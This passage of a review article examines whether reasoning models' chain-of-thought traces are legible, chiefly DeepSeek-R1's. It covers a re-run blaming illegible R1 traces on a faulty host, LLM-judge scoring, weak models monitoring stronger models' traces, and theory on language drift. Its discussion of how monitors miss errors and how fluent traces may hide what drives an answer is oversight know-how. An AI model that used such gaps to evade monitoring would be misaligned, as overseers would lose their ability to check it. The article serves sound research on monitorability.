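Jose also cut traces off at a legibility threshold and had the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, which he took as a sign that the illegible parts contribute to performance. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (October 2026), Sullivan and Koller still interpreted the result that way, describing the illegible text as useful to the model and therefore legible to it.

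However, truncating a trace also removes any readable text after the cut. A model stopped halfway through a well-written solution would do worse too. To isolate the value of the illegible words, Jose would have needed to cut readable traces of similar length at similar points and compare the drops in performance.

### The same experiment on another host

R1's weights are public, so any company can run the model and sell access to it. Jose used R1 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to such companies, and all his R1 requests went to one called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reports having used R1 extensively through OpenRouter and usually finding its traces fluent, even when they were long and the questions were hard.

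Some R1 traces in Jose's paper looked very different. One contains the fragment "different fates takeoffwhetherdenumg products, thus answer a 2". nostalgebraist calls this "token soup" because it resembles text made by picking tokens almost at random. nostalgebraist had seen it before from badly configured servers, where it also appeared in final answers, so it wasn't a special way of reasoning.

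In April 2026, nostalgebraist therefore repeated the R1 experiment with Jose's own code. In a first attempt, some requests went to Azure, whose responses often had no final answer, apparently because they reached the length limit during the trace. The full re-run used only Novita, another host.

| R1 on GPQA Diamond, without answer choices | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.30 | 2.28 |
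| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

(Jose's paper puts 29.4% of the original traces at 7 or more, a figure that nostalgebraist could not reproduce from the published data. The new figure is far lower than either.)

Only three of the new traces scored as high as 5, and GPT-4o's written criticisms of them were mild. It called one repetitive and the naming of a chemical in another "somewhat convoluted".

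It isn't certain which host was running R1 properly. Both apparently stored the model's weights as 8-bit numbers, a common way to save memory, so the storage format doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so that version can't serve as the standard for comparison. nostalgebraist instead judges the hosts by the accuracy of their answers, since a damaged copy of the model should give worse ones.

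The gain in fully correct answers is 3.9 points over roughly 300 responses, so it could be chance. The fall in wrong answers, from 40.3% to 28.8%, is less likely to be. On questions where Targon's traces averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Choosing the questions by Targon's worst traces probably exaggerates that gap, but Targon's copy of R1 still seems more likely to be the faulty one, since it made more mistakes. The re-run doesn't show what was wrong with it.

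Jose accepted the criticism. He called the re-run "pretty convincing" evidence that bad hosting had contaminated his results, and said the paper therefore lacks good evidence for some of its claims. He thought he should have tested how capable R1 was on each host instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels.

He kept one argument, that illegible text may help a model reach the right answer even if clear text would have helped it more. He thinks text that a model can use better than people can is still a worry for anyone who wants to monitor the model. In an earlier test, he had generated 100 responses to each of 100 questions. Overall, more legible traces were hardly more likely to be correct, although on many individual questions accuracy either rose or fell as legibility increased.

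nostalgebraist agrees that the re-run doesn't settle this. It suggests that R1 did worse with gibberish than with clear reasoning, but R1 might have done worse still if it had stopped as soon as the gibberish began. nostalgebraist suspects that the gibberish was useless even by that comparison, but calls this a hunch and did not test it.

### Which results survive

R1's high illegibility score isn't reliable. Neither is the comparison with R1-Zero, because the re-run covered only R1. Jose had used OpenRouter for R1-Zero too, so its score of 4.59 could come from the same kind of fault.

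Jose's study gives no usable estimate of what DeepSeek's fixes did for R1's legibility. The gap between the 4.59 and the new 2.28 doesn't show that the fixes halved illegibility, because the first model may have run on a broken host and the second ran on a working one. The original pair of scores is also unreliable, since a bad host could make a readable model and an unreadable one look equally bad. DeepSeek's own complaint about R1-Zero's readability doesn't depend on outside hosts, so it remains valid, but it isn't quantified.

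Jose thinks his results for Qwen models, including QwQ, are less sensitive to the choice of host, but he isn't confident. The finding about Claude is more secure because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights for others to run, and a hosting fault would have made its traces worse rather than better. But it is now unclear how far ahead of R1 Claude was.

The questions on which Targon's traces were least legible were harder than average. Novita's R1 got 48% of them wrong, compared with 28.8% of the whole set. But harder questions usually take longer traces, and a faulty server has more chances to derail a long trace than a short one. Some of the apparent effect of difficulty on legibility may therefore have come from running longer traces on a faulty server.

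### Difficult or unreadable?

Jose also said in his reply that GPT-4o had given inflated illegibility scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, though he considered this a smaller weakness. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026), a post from the same month on the forum LessWrong, describes failed attempts to reproduce illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using a language model to detect it. Its author found that different judges gave rather inconsistent scores, and suspected that the judges were reacting to things such as Chinese words, even where the words made sense in context.

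One of the three Novita traces that scored 5 shows how this can happen. GPT-4o marked it down partly because its chemical notation might confuse readers who don't know SMILES, a standard way of writing molecules as text. The notation wouldn't confuse a chemist, and a trace about molecules can hardly avoid naming them. A judge that counts such notation as illegible will give higher scores to traces on harder subjects, however well they are written.

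Trace length can mislead in a similar way. The post's author also told Jose about an unpublished test in which QwQ was given one of its complete traces and then answered the question several times. Traces that GPT-4o had graded as more illegible led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared once the author accounted for trace length. The test therefore doesn't clearly support Jose's argument that illegible text is useful.

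Emmons and colleagues tried to separate difficulty from unreadability when they wrote the instructions for their judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge grades legibility from 0 to 4, and a trace can earn full marks even if its reasoning is confused or goes down a wrong path, as long as a person could follow it. A separate coverage grade measures whether the trace contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. For a question about the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, the trace "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage.

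To test the judge, the researchers damaged good traces by encoding them as strings of characters, replacing words with nonsense, or switching languages every few words. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0 and 50%. This is good evidence that the judge detects gibberish. It is weaker evidence that the judge can make finer distinctions, such as whether a dense but correct argument is clear to the person who asked for it.

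On real traces from difficult benchmarks, the scores were close to the maximum.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage | Legibility with a second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% | 93.6% |

The second judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model. The main judge gave every trace from the five tested models at least half marks. It found language switching only in R1's traces, which occasionally included passages in Chinese.

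These results fit the re-run much better than they fit Jose's original scores, but they also differ from those scores partly because Emmons and colleagues graded only traces that led to correct answers. They did this so that a model's confusion over problems it can't solve wouldn't lower its legibility score. In Jose's data, 42 of the 60 R1 traces that scored 7 or more led to wrong answers, so the same filter would have excluded most of his worst cases. The filter is reasonable for comparing models, but a person trying to find out why a model failed has to read the traces it excludes.

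They advise developers not to use the scores as a training objective, because a measure tends to become unreliable once it is a target. More generally, training a model to change how its reasoning looks may also change what that reasoning reveals.

### Can a weaker model use the trace?

Researchers can also test legibility by giving the trace to a reader and seeing whether it helps, instead of asking a judge for an opinion. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito define legibility by how easily a weaker model can work with a stronger model's reasoning. They had in mind cheap models that monitor expensive ones and small models that learn from the traces of large ones.

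Researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They cut each trace into steps and showed a weaker model progressively longer opening portions. The weaker models were Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-Mini and a 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. After each portion, the weaker model could write up to 1,024 tokens of its own before answering.

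The main score, first-order transfer utility, is the weaker model's average accuracy over all these points. If the weaker model sees the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of a trace and answers correctly only from 60% onwards, the trace scores 3/5, or 0.6. If the crucial step came only in the last lines, the trace would score 0.2, even though the weaker model would still answer correctly after seeing all of it. The table shows where some of the 12 models rank on this score and on the brevity of their traces, with 1 the best.

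| Model | Accuracy | Usefulness to weaker models | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| OpenReasoning-32B (NVIDIA) | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Magistral Small (September 2025 version) | 62% | 12 | 2 |

R1 ranks third, a good result for DeepSeek's recipe. But Magistral Small ranks last, although Mistral built its recipe around a language bonus. The distilled model, which learned from the filtered traces DeepSeek prepared for R1, ranks tenth. QwQ ranks fourth, even though Alibaba had to screen its traces for repetition and mixed languages before training Qwen3 on them. The models differ in too many ways for the ranking to isolate the effect of either fix, but staying in one language isn't enough to make a trace useful to a weaker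 reader.

Longer traces tended to be more useful (a correlation of 0.68), and R1's were among the longest and more repetitive than most. They write out nearly everything and then check it again, which tires a person but may help a small model. The ranking stayed broadly similar after a statistical correction for length, so length isn't the whole explanation. It also changed little when the researchers used only the portions before the answer first appeared, so weaker models weren't simply copying an early answer.

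Traces from more accurate models were somewhat less useful to weaker models, with a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve models but ranked eleventh for usefulness. One would expect this if strong models skip steps they don't need. This is a problem for oversight because people most want to check the strongest models.

The researchers then tested monitoring by asking weak models to judge whether a trace was correct. Some of the wrong traces were natural failures. In others, a larger model had inserted a mistake into a correct trace and carried it through to the end. The results are F1 scores, which are high only if the monitor catches most of the wrong traces without flagging many correct ones. On mathematics, monitors scored 0.90 on R1's traces with inserted errors and 0.85 on its natural failures. On GPT-OSS-120B's traces,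 they scored 0.83 and 0.47.

Across models, traces that were more useful to a weaker reader were also easier to monitor on mathematics. On the law school puzzles, they led to fewer false alarms but didn't help the monitor catch more errors. On science questions, the relationship disappeared after a correction for length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that small models lack the facts to check graduate-level science, however clear the trace is.

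The test measured usefulness only on problems that all twelve models had solved, which are bound to be among the easier ones. It would therefore largely miss drift that makes traces hard to follow mainly on harder problems. It also had no human readers, and the researchers acknowledge that people may find different traces easy to follow than models do.

### Real readability or only fluency?

R1 provides the most direct evidence that the fixes restore real readability. When the model ran on a working host, GPT-4o found little wrong with R1's traces, Gemini scored them near the maximum, and small models could use them to solve problems and catch errors. DeepSeek had found R1-Zero hard to read, so some change between R1-Zero and R1 seems to have helped. But none of these tests included a copy of R1 trained without the fixes.

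Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, come closer to a controlled test of the first fix. They trained small models by reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured the "sufficiency" of each trace. They removed the final answer from the trace and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The trace scored 1 if the two answers matched, because it evidently contained enough to determine the answer by itself, and 0 otherwise.

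Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks when a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was rewarded only for correct answers. On matrix puzzles, for example, accuracy could improve while the trace shrank to a general plan or a partial restatement of the operations. A reader could understand every sentence of such a plan but be unable to check the result.

A small amount of fine-tuning on good traces before reinforcement learning raised sufficiency substantially, and it continued to rise during reinforcement learning. This is the strongest support for cold-start data in any of these studies, because it suggests that the benefit can last even when training rewards only answers. Even without the fine-tuning, tasks whose traces started out sufficient tended to end that way (correlation 0.62). However, the models were small, and the example traces were chosen for the quality of their reasoning, so rewriting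 a poor argument in better prose might not have the same effect. The researchers also call their measure permissive, because GPT-4o-mini can fill in some missing steps itself.

Some evidence suggests that rewarding correctness makes traces harder to read, even by a judge's standards. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) used the grading method of Emmons and colleagues on models trained in different ways. Compared with the starting model, training for correctness alone lowered average legibility by 2.1 points, and training for faithfulness alone raised it by 1.5. The changes are small, but the gain is interesting because the faithfulness training aimed to make the model use its reasoning, not to make the reasoning look tidy.

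Ratings from human readers support the opposing case, that the fixes restore only fluency. In the study by Bhambri and colleagues, people rated R1's traces as harder to follow than summaries, explanations or short traces written by a program. They also rated R1's traces as more mentally demanding (4.65, against 2.31 to 2.92 for the other three types) and more frustrating (4.58, against 2.04 to 2.42). All of these traces had led to correct answers.

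This result matters to anyone who hopes to show such traces to users, but it doesn't test the fixes, because the participants never saw a trace from R1-Zero, which they might have found far worse. They compared long working-out with texts written to be short or clear, and most people would probably rate even an expert's rough working below such texts.

Even a reader who follows every sentence of a trace may not learn which ones affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step affected a model's answer, then tested how well the text alone indicates this. The important steps could be identified reasonably well in wrong responses, but hardly at all in correct ones. So a reader may not be able to tell whether a fluent sentence such as "let me check this again" is where the model corrected itself or made no difference.

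In some cases, none of the steps matters much. Yu and colleagues also cut traces off at successive points and compared the model's confidence in its final answer at each point with its confidence after the whole trace. At the end of training, the difference was close to zero on 18 of the 40 tasks, so the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to reason. When they trained the model to answer such puzzles without any trace, it did about as well. Even a perfectly readable trace on one of these tasks would therefore contribute little to the answer. On tasks where accuracy had risen by more than 50 points, however, the model reliably came to depend more on its trace, and the trace became more sufficient.

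DeepSeek warned about unwarranted trust and rewrote the traces that R1's style comes from. Both are reasons not to take fluent prose as a sign of careful reasoning, though neither makes the prose unreadable. The tests of R1 support the claim that readers can follow its traces, at least when the answer is correct, but not the stronger claim that following a trace tells them why the model gave its answer.

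The evidence that the language reward alone improves readability is much weaker. The studies that come closest to isolating a cause are about fine-tuning or rewards for the content of the reasoning. Staying in one language obviously helps someone who can read only that language, but no test described here compares how well people or weaker models follow traces from models that differ only in whether they were trained with the reward.

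### Does readability have to cost accuracy?

Sullivan and Koller approach the question through mathematics. They call outcome-based reinforcement learning "RLVR", short for reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, and define a model's language drift as

LD(π) = average over questions x of KL( P_human(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

Here π is the model, P_human is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Drift is large when the model gives very low probability to text people would often write.

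Their first theorem is that training on answers alone sets no upper limit on drift. Their second is that supervised fine-tuning does set one, because it keeps pulling the model towards a fixed set of examples. The first theorem holds for any starting model, however clear its cold-start traces, but it means only that unlimited drift is possible, so it is compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding that good traces can improve further.

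A third theorem shows that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can reach. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers can't make the traces of frontier models easier to monitor without harming performance. They say DeepSeek's small performance loss from its language-consistency reward is consistent with this.

The theorem is weaker than that conclusion because the definition counts changes in the answers as well as in the traces. Suppose that people answer a certain question correctly 90% of the time and give one particular wrong answer otherwise, whatever trace they have written. A model writes exactly the same traces as people but gets the answer right 99% of the time. Its drift is

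0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.01) ≈ 0.14

If the model becomes right 99.99% of the time, its drift rises to about 0.60, even though the wording of its traces hasn't changed. The drift grows without limit as the errors disappear. This definition therefore counts a model as having drifted from human language when it is only more reliable than people.

Sullivan and Koller recognize that the drift can come from the answers alone. They reply that on problems people can't solve, human-like traces would mostly be wrong, so a model that wrote them and still answered correctly would be using the words in a new sense. But a model could instead write a correct argument that no person had thought of, in language people can follow. That would also count as drift, because the model would have shifted probability away from the mistaken arguments people usually write. So the theorem doesn't show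 that writing clearly reduces accuracy. Sullivan and Koller also say it is uncertain whether language mixing is drift in their sense, since bilingual people do it too. The proof therefore applies least clearly to the habit that a language reward suppresses.

Their experiments are more informative about when to expect trouble. Models drifted further under reinforcement learning than under fine-tuning when a task required an ability the pretrained model didn't already have. Models also developed different linguistic habits in separate training runs, even when the runs used the same starting model and data. A weaker model from the same family might therefore be unable to follow the traces it was supposed to monitor, even if it was trained on the same problems.
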